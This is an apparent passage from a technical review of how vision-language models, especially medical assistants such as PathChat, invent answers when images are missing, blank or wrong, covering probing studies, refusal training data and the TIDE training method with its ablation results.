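A model that uses images well can also produce mirages. On DocVQA, the five models in the table averaged 12% accuracy without images and 89% with them, so they were clearly using the documents. Yet they gave a substantive answer to 39% of the questions when the document was missing. The first proposition can't explain this, because a model that ignored the images would score much lower on DocVQA.

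### How a model may fill in a missing image

The second proposition covers cases with no valid image. Ahmed and colleagues prove its first part, that the ordinary loss does not depend on the model's reply in these cases, so two models with the same loss can behave completely differently after a failed upload.

The model must still produce some reply. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it behaves as if it had received the kind of image that usually comes with the question. Their formula can be written as a sum over all possible images $v$, where $\hat p(v \mid q)$ is the model's learned estimate of which images accompany question $q$, and $\varnothing$ stands for the absent image:

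$$p_\theta(a \mid q,\varnothing) = \sum_{v} \hat p(v \mid q)\; p_\theta(a \mid q,v)$$

Without the image, the model's answer is an average of the answers it would give to each possible image, weighted by how likely each image is. If one kind of image is far more likely than the rest, the average is close to the answer for that kind.

For example, suppose that 70% of the training photographs paired with "What is this mole?" show melanoma and 30% show harmless moles. Suppose also that the model replies "melanoma" to 90% of the melanoma photographs and 5% of the harmless ones. Without a photograph, it would reply "melanoma" with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.645$. If it always filled in the most likely kind of photograph, the probability would be 0.9.

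This would explain why invented diagnoses lean towards disease. People collect and publish medical images because they show something notable, so a likely image for a question about a mole shows a dangerous one. The wide variety in Gemini-3-Pro's 200 replies per image type also fits better with the model averaging over many possible images than with it using only the most likely one.

Ahmed and colleagues assume the averaging formula without proving it, and researchers cannot confirm it from the model's replies. If the model accurately estimates which images accompany a question and reads them correctly, the average equals $p(a \mid q)$, the probability of each answer given the question alone. A model that uses only the text and never represents any image would give the same replies with the same probabilities, so researchers have to examine what happens inside the model to tell the two apart.

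Neither proposition covers reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and a grader scores them. OpenAI explains o3's behaviour by saying that reasoning models may learn to be overconfident because successful attempts earn a high reward. If a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, always replying "no" to the fracture question earns 0.9 points on average. This training would discourage refusals, whereas the ordinary loss only fails to teach them. OpenAI changed the incentive for GPT-5 by rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks.

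### Evidence from inside the models

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that mirages have two different causes. In some cases, the model forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there, which they call a spurious image, and answers from that. In others, it answers directly from patterns in the text, which they call a textual bias. The averaging formula describes something like a spurious image, while the small model trained on ReXVQA can only have used textual patterns.

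The team studied Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. Their main experiments took replies to questions with the image attached and tested whether the model had used it. They removed the image and asked again, then labelled the original reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if it expressed uncertainty or said it could not answer.

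They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict this label from the numbers inside the model. To keep the probes from simply recognising certain topics, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for cases where, with the same image, one phrasing led to a mirage-like reply and another did not.

On VQA-RAD, linear probes of the models' main internal activations predicted the label correctly 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the probes reached 65% and 68% for Ovis but only about 57% for Qwen. A classifier given only the words of the replies did worse, but sometimes only slightly. For Ovis on MedXpertQA, it reached 66.7%, compared with 68% for the probe.

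Another kind of probe, which used the change in activations when the team added the image, reached 96% or more on VQA-RAD for both models. This result is less surprising given that the labels depend on what the model does without the image.

The labels are also a weak guide to whether a model used the image. On the fracture question, a model that reads every X-ray perfectly will answer "no" 90% of the time. If it also answers "no" whenever the X-ray is missing, its answers with and without the image will match in 90% of cases. If the matching answers are also worded similarly, they would all count as mirage-like, even though the model read the X-ray when it was provided.

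The case for two separate causes rests mainly on differences between benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that VQA-RAD is easier to probe because nearly all its mirages involve spurious images, while the other benchmarks contain both kinds of mirage. They used GPT-5-mini to classify whether a person would need the image to answer each question. Among questions with mirage-like replies, it classified 98% as needing the image in VQA-RAD, 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA.

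They also measured how much the question text helps Ovis find the right answer. Their Prior Harnessing Index is the log-probability of the correct answer given the question, minus its log-probability given only the prompt "What is the answer?" The average was 1.20 for MMMU-Pro, 0.30 for MedXpertQA and −0.41 for VQA-RAD. On average, the text of VQA-RAD questions made the correct answer less likely, which suggests that Ovis could not get it from the text alone.

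One of Ben-Levi and colleagues' own results counts against this account. If mixed causes made the other benchmarks hard to probe, training probes only on questions that need the image should help, but those probes still reached just 58%. They reply that a person and the model may need the image for different things. They may be right, but that would also weaken the evidence from GPT-5-mini's judgements, which rely on the human standard.

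No probe tested directly for a spurious image, for example by checking whether a model's activations when it invents a kidney slide resemble its activations when it receives a real one. Ben-Levi and colleagues found no sign of mirages in the image encoder or the projector, so any spurious image would have to form in the language model. They describe the two causes as a hypothesis and call for experiments that change the activations and observe the effect on the replies.

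The two causes may need different remedies. Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that removing predictable questions from the training data would reduce textual biases but probably not spurious images, which they expect to require changes to the model's internal representations. They tested neither remedy. Ahmed and colleagues respond that the ordinary loss penalises neither cause, so a developer can train the model to decline inputs that lack valid evidence without first finding out which cause is at work. Adding more ordinary examples is not enough. After they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on valid images alone, it still answered nearly every question about a blank or wrong image.

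## Fixed refusal sentences in PathChat's training data

Lu and colleagues wrote examples of declining into the training data of PathChat, their pathology assistant, using two fixed sentences.

Of PathChat's 456,916 training instructions, 8,550 (1.9%) are refusal examples, which Lu and colleagues call guardrail instructions. Some ask about an image that isn't there, such as "Describe this histology image of a lung mass". The desired reply, here called the upload reply, is "Sorry, I cannot assist you since you have not uploaded any image." Others come with a picture from MS COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. For these, the desired reply, here called the scope reply, is "Sorry I can only assist you with queries related to pathology."

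Lu and colleagues do not report how many of the 8,550 examples use each reply, or what requests accompany the photographs.

### What the model can learn from each contrast

The refusal examples only make sense next to the rest of the training data, which contains four relevant cases.

| Training case | Visual tokens | Desired reply | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide with a question | 128 per image | An answer | 365,134, in four formats |
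| General question without an image | None | An answer | 83,232 |
| Request about an image that never arrived | None | The upload reply | Part of the 8,550 |
| COCO photograph with a request | 128 per image | The scope reply | The rest of the 8,550 |

"Describe this histology image of a lung mass" is a valid request when a slide comes with it. PathChat's data include 168,440 instructions in the "description" format, so similar wording probably appears with slides too. Where the wording is the same, the model can use only the visual tokens to determine whether to describe or decline. Lu and colleagues omit these tokens when there is no image, so the training case looks the same as a failed upload.

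This works only if the two sets of requests are worded similarly. If the developers wrote the refusal requests from a handful of templates, the model could learn to recognise the templates instead of checking for visual tokens. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they matched the wording.

The general questions prevent a different shortcut. Without them, "decline whenever there are no visual tokens" would fit the training data perfectly, and PathChat would refuse to explain which stains help to confirm a lung adenocarcinoma. With them, that rule fails on 83,232 examples. The opposite shortcut, answering whenever there are no visual tokens, fails on far fewer. A model that ignored the wording of requests without images would do best to give a refusal a probability of at most

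$$\frac{8{,}550}{8{,}550 + 83{,}232} \approx 9.3\%$$

The true limit is lower, because some of the 8,550 examples come with photographs. To do better than this, the model has to learn which requests refer to an image, and how well it learns that depends on how varied the requests are. The one published example contains the word "image". If most of the others do too, the model may rely on that word and answer "Is this malignant?" as if it had received a slide.

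Refusal examples were rare during training. Lu and colleagues trained PathChat on each instruction once, in batches of 128, according to their supplement. An average batch therefore held about 102 instructions with slides, 23 general questions and 2.4 refusal examples.

That may still be enough, because a fixed sentence is easy to learn. Once the model has produced "Sorry", it only has to choose between two continuations. As printed, these differ at the next character, which is a comma in the upload reply but not in the scope reply. Every word after that is predictable and adds almost nothing to the loss, so nearly all the training signal from a refusal example is about whether to decline and which reason to give.

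Fixed wording also lets a developer count refusals with a text search, without needing a second model to judge them.

However, the fixed sentences cannot adapt to the situation. If the software lost the file, "you have not uploaded any image" is wrong from the user's point of view, although it reveals the problem. The out-of-scope reply is less helpful. A pathologist who attached a holiday photograph by mistake learns that the assistant handles only pathology, which she already knew, but not that the wrong picture arrived.

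### What COCO photographs leave undecided

COCO photographs and tissue slides differ in almost every way. The photographs show people, animals, furniture and streets, while most slides show pink and purple tissue under a microscope. At least two rules would separate them:

- decline everyday photographs;
- decline everything except tissue slides.

A model trained on PathChat's data could learn to refuse only everyday photographs, or to refuse anything that is not a pathology slide. Both rules give the desired reply for every slide and COCO photograph in the training data, so the training loss does not distinguish between them. Only the second would reject a chest X-ray. This is an inference from the training examples, since Lu and colleagues did not test such images.

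A close-up of a skin lesion is harder to classify. The narrow rule might cover it because it is a photograph, but it looks little like a street scene and the question will be medical. PathChat could wrongly refuse a photograph of a removed organ under either rule, because pathologists use such photographs but they are not slides. To treat them as valid, PathChat would need to have seen enough of them with ordinary answers in training.

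PathChat's image encoder may influence which rule the model learns. The encoder started as UNI, which was trained on 100 million tissue patches from 100,426 slides. Lu and colleagues trained it further on 1.18 million captioned pathology images, then kept it fixed during instruction tuning. Only a test with X-rays can show how it represents them. It might give both X-rays and photographs features that resemble no tissue, which would favour the broad rule. Or it might represent the grey textures of an X-ray much as it represents tissue, which would give the language model little basis for declining.

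Lu and colleagues built PathChat from a pathology encoder and Llama 2, a language model that had never been trained on images. LLaVA-Med, by contrast, started from LLaVA, which had been trained on everyday scenes. Teaching PathChat to refuse out-of-scope images was therefore easier in one respect, because its scope examples did not have to counteract earlier training to answer questions about photographs.

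The requests paired with the COCO photographs are unreported, but they affect what the model learns to decline. If they were everyday questions, such as "What is the dog doing?", the model could learn to decline based on the wording alone, and might then answer a pathology question about the same dog. If they were all pathology questions, the model was trained to decline when the photograph doesn't fit the question, and it is harder to predict how it would reply to an everyday question about the dog. A mixture would be best, because the model could not then choose its reply from the wording alone.

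Blank images match neither kind of refusal example, since they produce visual tokens, unlike a missing image, but look nothing like a street scene. Neither fixed sentence would be a good reply, because the user did upload an image and may well be asking about pathology.

The examples also don't show whether the model should refuse images of animal tissue. Lu and colleagues filtered out animal data by using pattern matching to remove captions and passages with keywords such as "rat" and "pig", and they removed experimental studies in the same way. The filter adds no refusals, so a model that applies what it learned from human slides will diagnose a rat liver. The filter also checks only text, so an animal slide could pass if its caption doesn't mention the species.

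The discarded animal material could have supplied refusal examples. These would probably help when a user states the species. When the picture is the only clue, they might lead the model to refuse questions about human slides, because training would pair nearly identical tissue with an answer in one example and a refusal in another.

### What Lu and colleagues did not show

PathChat's training data contained refusals, but Lu and colleagues do not report how often the model declines when it should, so readers cannot tell how well the refusals worked. Their benchmark has 105 multiple-choice and 260 open-ended questions about pathology cases, and no everyday photographs. They write that real-world use would probably require further improvement and validation so that the model consistently recognises invalid queries, such as those that are nonsensical or unrelated to pathology.

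In one test, PathChat received a multiple-choice question about the diagnosis and a short clinical summary, with details such as the patient's age, symptoms and radiology findings, but no slide. Lu and colleagues report that its performance was "substantially lower" than with the slide. They conclude that PathChat gets much of its predictive power from the image and does not rely on the summary alone.

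It is unclear from the text whether PathChat chose wrong options or gave the upload reply. Either would lower its accuracy, because only correct diagnoses earn credit (GPT-4V's refusals were also counted as errors). If PathChat declined every question, it would score zero, however much it could have inferred from the summary. Random guessing among the ten options would score about 10%.

LLaVA 1.5, a general model, got 25.7% of the 105 questions right with the slide alone and 50.5% with the slide and the summary, so the summaries evidently contain a lot of information about the diagnosis. If PathChat scored far below what a model could achieve by using them well, refusals could be part of the reason, and the drop would partly reflect its refusal training. Lu and colleagues' conclusion about the image is probably right, given that PathChat scored 78.1% with slides alone, but this test supports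 it only if the model answered the questions instead of refusing. Counting the replies that asked for an upload would show whether it did.

PathChat's scores on valid questions set an upper limit on its unnecessary refusals. With the slide and the summary, it answered 94 of the 105 multiple-choice questions correctly, so it declined at most 11. On open-ended questions about treatment, prognosis and further tests, which mostly don't require looking at a slide, it was right about 80% of the time where two pathologists agreed on the grading, so it declined at most about a fifth of those. PathChat therefore did not learn to refuse everything, but a model that never refused could have achieved the same scores.

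### Refusal examples in later assistants

Chen, Weishaupt and colleagues (2025) trained PathChat's successor, PathChat+, on about two and a half times as many instructions (*A Clinical-Grade Agentic and Generative AI-driven Copilot for Human Pathology*). Outside pathology, *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes an assistant with its own fixed refusal sentence: "I'm sorry, I'm specialized in medical chest X-ray analysis."

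| Assistant | Refusal examples | Images to decline | Refusal for a missing image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathChat | 8,550 of 456,916 (1.9%) | COCO photographs | Yes, the upload reply |
| PathChat+ | 8,034 of 1,133,241 (0.7%) | COCO-type photographs and other non-pathology images | None described |
| Chest X-ray assistant | A "small" set, no count given | Everyday images, ultrasound, CT and MRI | None described |

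Chen and colleagues kept the scope reply word for word but used it for a wider range of images. They had trained a classifier to find non-pathology images in their source material, such as photographs of laboratory equipment or people. Their refusal examples combine everyday photographs with non-pathology images, which are probably the ones this classifier found. If so, they are more useful than COCO alone, because a photograph of a microscope in a pathology lecture is closer to pathology than a photograph of a street, and a pathologist might attach one by accident.

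The upload reply seems to be gone from PathChat+'s training data. Chen and colleagues describe only refusals of queries unrelated to pathology image analysis. They count 8,034 refusal examples and 8,034 images used for them, which suggests that every refusal example came with an image and that none dealt with a missing one. The number of text-only instructions rose from 83,232 to 289,881. If this reading is correct, every request without an image in the new training data received an answer. PathChat+ could then be worse than PathChat at noticing a failed upload, even though it is better at pathology.

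The scores that Chen and colleagues report cannot confirm or rule this out, because none of their tests requires a model to decline. Their six benchmarks pair pathology images with questions about diagnosis, tissue type or visible features. PathChat+ outperforms PathChat on these benchmarks, and on a set of 150 slides its first diagnosis was correct in 80% of cases, eight percentage points more than PathChat's.

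Missing images would matter a great deal in SlideSeek, the system that Chen and colleagues built around PathChat+. A supervising language model plans the examination of a whole slide, and other models fetch regions of it and pass them to PathChat+ to describe. The system examines 47 regions per slide on average. If the slide viewer failed to deliver one, no person would be there to notice, and an invented description could enter the evidence for the diagnosis. A reply asking for an upload would at least let the other models act on the failure.

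The developers of the chest X-ray assistant chose harder pictures to decline. Ultrasound, CT and MRI images are medical and mostly grey, like X-rays, so the model has to learn something closer to "decline whatever is not an X-ray" than "decline everyday photographs". The listed examples do not include X-rays of other parts of the body, so the model could easily accept a knee X-ray, which is outside its field. Every set of refusal examples narrows the gap between what the model learns to decline and the edge of its field without closing it, so developers have to choose which near misses matter most to their users.

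This chest X-ray assistant was also trained to refuse trivia questions, such as one about the capital of France, and random keyboard input. GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, wrote some of these prompts. PathChat's two refusal sentences cover neither case when no image is present. A trivia question does not refer to a missing picture, so PathChat's training favours answering it. Refusing to name the capital of France is a product design choice, since the answer harms nobody. The case for refusing random keyboard input is stronger, because any medical reply to it would be invented.

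According to *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, the refusal set reduces hallucinations on unfamiliar inputs and replies to accidental ones, though it is not meant to be comprehensive. The description of the set gives no figures for either effect. The claim is believable for inputs similar to the training examples but much less certain for others. To find out which refusal examples cause an improvement, researchers need to train otherwise identical models with and without them, as Ahmed and colleagues did for blank and wrong images.

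A system can also detect an out-of-scope image and answer anyway. *Path-RAG* (2024) describes a system that selects important patches of a pathology image to help LLaVA-Med answer questions about it. The system first counts the cell nuclei in the image. If it finds fewer than five, it treats the image as non-pathology. It could decline at that point, but it skips patch selection and sends the whole image to LLaVA-Med.

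The nucleus count would be a crude reason to refuse an image, though. It would exclude most holiday photographs and X-rays, but accept rat liver, which has plenty of nuclei. It could also reject valid slides of scar tissue or fat, where nuclei are sparse. In *Path-RAG*, the user only loses the benefit of the selected patches when such a mistake occurs.

These recipes come from pathology and chest radiology. They do not show whether assistants for CT, dermatology, ophthalmology, remote sensing, chemistry or general microscopy are trained in similar ways, which would require a separate survey of their training data.

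## Training on the same question with blank and wrong images

A model trained on PathChat's refusal examples might recognise their wording instead of checking the image. To prevent this, a developer can pair the same question with different images and train the model to answer only when the image is the right one. Ahmed and colleagues did this with their method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence). Earlier projects changed the question or the answer options instead of the image.

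### False premises and unsolvable questions

Vision-language models tend to agree with whatever an instruction assumes. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, attributed this to training sets in which every instruction fits its image. They used GPT-4 to write LRV-Instruction, a training set of 400,000 instructions, some of which contain a false premise. These instructions mention an object or activity that is not in the image, give an object in the image the wrong attribute, or change a fact such as a name or date. The desired reply corrects the mistake.

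GPT-4 worked mostly from written descriptions of regions in each picture, without seeing the picture itself. Ten experts checked 500 of the examples and found 85% of the replies acceptable, so about one in seven of the replies the model trained on was flawed.

The training still improved accuracy on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions. On the negative questions, accuracy rose from 54% to 68% for MiniGPT4 and from 55% to 78% for mPLUG-Owl. Accuracy on the positive questions also rose, by five and seven points, so the improvement did not come just from answering "no" more often. But every image in LRV-Instruction is valid, so training on it does not expose a model to blank or wrong ones.

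Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, tested whether models withhold an answer when a multiple-choice question has no correct one. Their benchmark has three types of problem:

- **Absent answer.** The options leave out the right answer. For example, a photograph of a dog comes with "Which animal is this?" and the options cat, horse and cow.
- **Incompatible answers.** The options do not fit the question, as when the same question offers red, blue and green.
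- **Incompatible question.** The question does not fit the image, as when it asks about a dog and the photograph shows a bridge.

Each unsolvable problem has a solvable partner from the general benchmark MMBench. According to *Dr. No*, the strictest score, dual accuracy, gives credit only if the model answers the solvable version correctly and declines the unsolvable one, so a model that declines everything scores zero. Most models that Miyai and colleagues tested, including GPT-4V and LLaVA-Next-34B, struggled to varying extents. *CLIP-UP* (2025) later introduced a lightweight way to equip existing models to decline unsolvable problems, both multiple-choice and open-ended.

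Only the incompatible-question type resembles giving the model a wrong image. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Miyai and colleagues created these mismatches by shuffling images and questions within a benchmark. TIDE instead keeps the question fixed and changes only the image, so the image alone determines whether the model should decline.

### Stage 1: matching a question to its image

TIDE has two stages. The first trains only the projector. For each question, the model receives five candidates: the right image, a wrong image from the same domain, a wrong image from another domain, and the right images for two other questions. Training raises the similarity between the question and its own image relative to the other four. If $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the question's vector and that of candidate $k$, and candidate 0 is the right image, the loss is

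$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\log \frac{e^{s_0/0.2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} e^{s_k/0.2}}$$

When all five similarities are equal, the right image gets a share of one fifth and the loss is $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. If the right image has a similarity of 0.5 and the others 0.1, its share is 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.43. This stage does not use the answers to the questions or teach the model any reply.

Ahmed and colleagues also prove a theorem, but it concerns a different loss from the one in their main experiments. In the theorem, the score of a candidate image $v_k$ is how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer $a$, compared with a blank image:

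$$A_k = \log p(a \mid q, v_k) - \log p(a \mid q, \varnothing)$$

A model that ignores images gives all five candidates the same score, so its loss on this contrast is always $\log 5$. If the images carry any information about the answers, a model that uses them can do better. Adding the contrast to the ordinary loss therefore ensures that the best solution uses the images. The ordinary loss alone favors such a solution only weakly when questions are predictable. Ahmed and colleagues state that they have not proved this for the cosine version. Even with the version the theorem covers, a model that uses its images well can still invent one when it has none.

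In a preliminary study, the team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the theorem's contrast. On 64 questions from the training data, the share for which it ranked the right image first rose from 75% to 94%. Its mirage rate on blank and wrong images hardly changed, falling from 75.9% to 71.8% by a judge that read only the replies. The formula explains why. The blank-image term is the same for all five candidates, so it cancels:

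$$\frac{e^{x_0-b}}{\sum_k e^{x_k-b}} = \frac{e^{x_0}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the log-probability of the answer with candidate $k$, and $b$ is its log-probability with the blank image. The training does not constrain $b$, so it does not constrain how the model replies to a blank image. The model had become better at identifying which image supported an answer, but its training included no examples of declining when no image did.

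### Stage 2: one question with four images

The second stage supplies those examples. It leaves the projector fixed and trains low-rank adapters in the language model. Every training question appears once each with its valid image, an all-black image, an in-domain wrong image and an out-of-domain wrong image. When the image is valid, the desired reply is the dataset's answer, $a$.

For the black image, the desired reply is "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank." For both wrong images, it opens in the same way but gives the reason that the image "does not show what the question is asking about". If $d_b$ and $d_w$ stand for these two refusals, the loss for one question is

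$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\tfrac{1}{4}\Big[\log p(a \mid q, v) + \log p(d_b \mid q, \varnothing) + \log p(d_w \mid q, v_{\text{in}}) + \log p(d_w \mid q, v_{\text{out}})\Big]$$

The team divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the reply. Without this step, the refusals would dominate the loss, because they are 16 and 23 tokens long while a typical answer has three.

One question in the development data is about bright areas around the aorta in a CT image. The table shows the target response in stage 2 for each input, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies before and after a preliminary version of TIDE.

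| Image | Desired reply | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right CT image | The dataset's answer | Probably fat deposits | "lymph nodes" |
| All black | Decline: blank | Probably fat deposits | Declined |
| Another image from the same domain | Decline: does not show the subject | Probably air or gas | Declined |
| A whiteboard | Decline: does not show the subject | Described the whiteboard and noted that it was not a medical image | Declined |

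The preliminary version used a different refusal for black images, and its training included no out-of-domain wrong images. The refusal of the whiteboard therefore generalized from the other refusal examples. Ahmed and colleagues chose this question by requiring that the original model fail on the black and in-domain wrong images and the trained model succeed, so it illustrates the task but not how often the trained model succeeds.

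Suppose that, partway through training, the model gives every token of the desired reply a probability of 0.6 for the right CT image, 0.9 for the black image, 0.5 for the other in-domain image and 0.8 for the whiteboard. The loss is then

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.51 + 0.11 + 0.69 + 0.22) \approx 0.38$$

The in-domain wrong image contributes most, so reducing the loss depends mainly on learning to decline there.

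All four inputs share the same question, but one is paired with an answer and the other three with a refusal. The model can't tell from the wording which response is correct, so it has to use the image to do well.

Refusals make up three quarters of the stage 2 examples, compared with 1.9% of PathChat's training instructions. But the team stopped training after 3,200 draws from the 12,000-example set, and about 2,400 of those draws were refusals, fewer than PathChat's 8,550.

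### The test and its judge

The questions come from the same ten datasets, half of them medical or biological, that the team used to test models without images. The team used 3,000 questions for training, 500 for development and 1,000 for the final test. It kept questions with the same image or identical wording in the same part, along with their substitute images, so that no test image or question appeared in training.

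Earlier experiments had already used 712 of the 1,000 test questions or their images. This could have inflated the results, but the team also reports the other 288 questions separately, and the mirage rate fell in every run on those too.

Ahmed and colleagues trained ten base models with the same settings. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times with different random seeds, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B twice each, and the other seven once, for a total of 15 runs. The main measure is the mirage rate on invalid inputs, the share of the 3,000 replies to blank and wrong images that count as mirages.

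GPT-5.5 judged each reply using the question and a short caption of the image that the model had received. A reply was not labelled a "mirage" if it pointed out the problem or truthfully described the wrong image, but a reply that described the missing subject as if it were visible always counted as one. Another model wrote the captions, which could have misled the judge, so the team repeated 12,000 judgements with the actual images. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases.

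To check the judge, two people labelled 420 replies without seeing its labels, and a third settled their 99 disagreements. After the sample was weighted to match the full set of replies, agreement between the judge and the human labels was moderate, with a kappa of 0.628 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The judge flagged 96% of the mirages that people identified, but about 40% of the replies it flagged were not mirages according to the human labels. The mirage rate was 39% by the judge's labels and 25% by the human labels. Agreement was high for blank images (0.91) and much lower for in-domain wrong images (0.60) and out-of-domain ones (0.37).

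The overcounting makes little difference to the measured benefit of TIDE. In the run that people checked, the mirage rate fell from 44.8% to 13.9% according to the judge and from 39.4% to 11.8% according to the human estimate, a reduction of about 70% in both cases.

The judge and human estimates differ widely for the model trained with stage 1 alone. The judge's estimate of its mirage rate was 69.7%, far above the untrained model's rate, while the human estimate was 34.8%, slightly below the untrained model's rate. Some of this gap probably comes from unintelligible replies, which the judge counts as mirages and people did not. Ahmed and colleagues' claim that stage 1 alone raises the mirage rate is therefore doubtful, although it does seem to damage the model. In another run, accuracy on the development questions with valid images fell from 49.0% to 36.4%.

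Ahmed and colleagues write that the human labels preserve the ranking of the five versions they checked, but in their appendix the order of three of them changes. The full method and stage 2 alone still have the lowest rates by either standard.

### How far the mirage rate fell

The mirage rate on invalid inputs fell in all 15 runs. Before training, it ranged from 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 88.2% for Idefics3-8B. After training, it ranged from 2.9% to 18.1%. The rate also fell in larger models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, where it went from 28.1% to 10.1%.

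The average results for the four Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs show where the improvement came from.

| Image | Mirage rate before | Mirage rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Out-of-domain wrong | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| In-domain wrong | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| All invalid inputs | 45.0% | 9.4% |

Blank images account for more than two thirds of the overall drop in mirage rate. They are also the easiest to catch by other means, such as pixel statistics. On in-domain wrong images, which resemble a misrouted scan, the rate fell by only about a third. After training, these images had the highest mirage rate of any image type in all 15 runs.

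The test contains no requests without an image, so these results do not cover failed uploads that leave no visual tokens.

The remaining mirages are concentrated in medical datasets. In the preliminary study, the model trained with stage 2 alone still produced mirages for 59% of the in-domain wrong images in ReXVQA and 56% of those in VQA-RAD, both of which cover chest images. The rate was 33% for PathVQA and only 8% for DocVQA. This may be because two chest X-rays look much more alike than two invoices do. Each rate is based on only 39 questions, but the differences are large.

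Some of these cases may not be model errors, because a substitute chest X-ray can fit the question as well as the right one. The team counted two such pairs among 3,000, which seems low for datasets of similar scans. If there are more, the training data contradict themselves, because the model is trained to answer a question about one X-ray and decline the same question about an equally suitable one. It could then learn to refuse valid images too.

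A model with a low mirage rate can also perform poorly. The run with the lowest rate, 2.9%, declined 44% of the questions with valid images. The four Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs, which differed only in their random seed, had final mirage rates between 5.5% and 14.4%, so a developer who trains a model once cannot be sure where in such a range its rate will be.

Stage 1 appears to contribute little on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For one seed, the mirage rate on the development questions was 6.1% with stage 2 alone and 6.0% with both stages. The team did not run stage 2 alone in the main comparison of models, so stage 1 might matter more on other models.

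The order of the stages can matter a lot. When the team ran stage 1 second on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model still declined blank images but resumed answering questions about wrong ones. On ten training questions in the preliminary study, the typical probability it gave to each token of its own refusals fell from about 98% to 19%, probably because stage 1 changed the image vectors after the language model had learned when to decline, and the fixed adapters could not adjust. Yet this reversed order gave a lower mirage rate in five of the 15 runs, including both runs with Gemma-3-12B, so no single order is best for all models.

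### Which training examples matter

To find out which examples cause the improvement, Ahmed and colleagues retrained the stage 2 adapters on different sets of examples for the same number of steps. These tests used stage 2 alone, one seed of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the 500 development questions. The table gives mirage rates according to GPT-5.5.

| Training examples | All invalid inputs | Blank | In-domain wrong | Out-of-domain wrong |
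|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| Valid and blank | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Valid and in-domain wrong | 30.9% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% |
| Valid and out-of-domain wrong | 41.1% | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 12.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% |
| All four kinds of image | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% |
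| Valid images with generic refusals | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
| LRV-Instruction | 73.9% | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% |
| All four, with random wrong images | 5.8% | 0% | 16.2% | 1.2% |
| All four, with one shared refusal | 5.5% | 0% | 14.8% | 1.8% |

Ordinary training on questions and answers with only valid images raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%, while accuracy on valid images rose from 49.0% to 56.2%. A developer who adapts a general model to pathology this way could therefore see better benchmark scores even as the model becomes less likely to detect a blank or wrong image.

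The change in reply length probably explains part of this. The original model writes full sentences and often describes a wrong image truthfully, which does not count as a mirage. The datasets' answers are usually a word or two, so the trained model gives short answers such as "beer" instead of describing the image. A judge that read only the replies, and gave no credit for truthful descriptions, recorded a smaller rise, from 74.1% to 100%. The original model's rate also rose to 89.9% without training when the team told it to answer directly. But reply length can't explain all of it, because the original model sometimes acknowledged that a blank image was a problem, and the trained model never did.

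The model trained on valid and blank images declined every blank image but still answered more than nine in ten questions about wrong images. A model can learn to decline blank images through a rule as simple as "decline if the picture is black", which doesn't depend on the question.

**Valid and wrong images.** Training on in-domain wrong images carried over well to out-of-domain ones, where the mirage rate was 5.0%. Training on out-of-domain wrong images carried over less well, with a rate of 47.8% on in-domain ones. This makes sense, because a model that can recognize a different chest image as wrong should also be able to recognize a whiteboard as wrong. Neither kind alone helped much with blank images, but training on both lowered the mirage rate on blank images to 21.8%, even though the model had never trained on one.

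The number of training steps was fixed, so adding more kinds of invalid image also raised the share of training examples that were refusals, from half to two thirds and then three quarters. Some of the improvement from combining them may come from this higher share. With all four kinds, the model refused 22.2% of the valid questions.

**Generic refusals.** This test trained the model to give the same refusal sentence used for wrong images, but in response to unanswerable questions about valid images instead of blank and wrong images. The questions came from 36 templates and asked, for example, when the picture was taken or what lay outside the frame. The model learned to decline such questions, yet it still produced mirages for 77.3% of the invalid inputs. It answered nearly every invalid input in seven of the ten domains and declined more often in the three document domains, whose questions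 resembled the templates. This suggests that the model learned to recognise the questions rather than check the images. Training on a larger and more varied set of questions might carry over better to invalid images, but the result shows that learning a refusal sentence is not enough to make a model refuse them reliably.

The team trained the model on 12,000 examples from the LRV-Instruction dataset, half of them with false premises. The model's mirage rate was then 73.9%, well above the original model's. Training it to correct false questions about valid images did not teach it to decline sensible questions when the image was invalid. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LRV-Instruction, which was built for other models and mostly from general pictures, while half of the test domains are medical or biological. Its replies are also at most 30 words long, which may have had an effect similar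 to training on valid images only.

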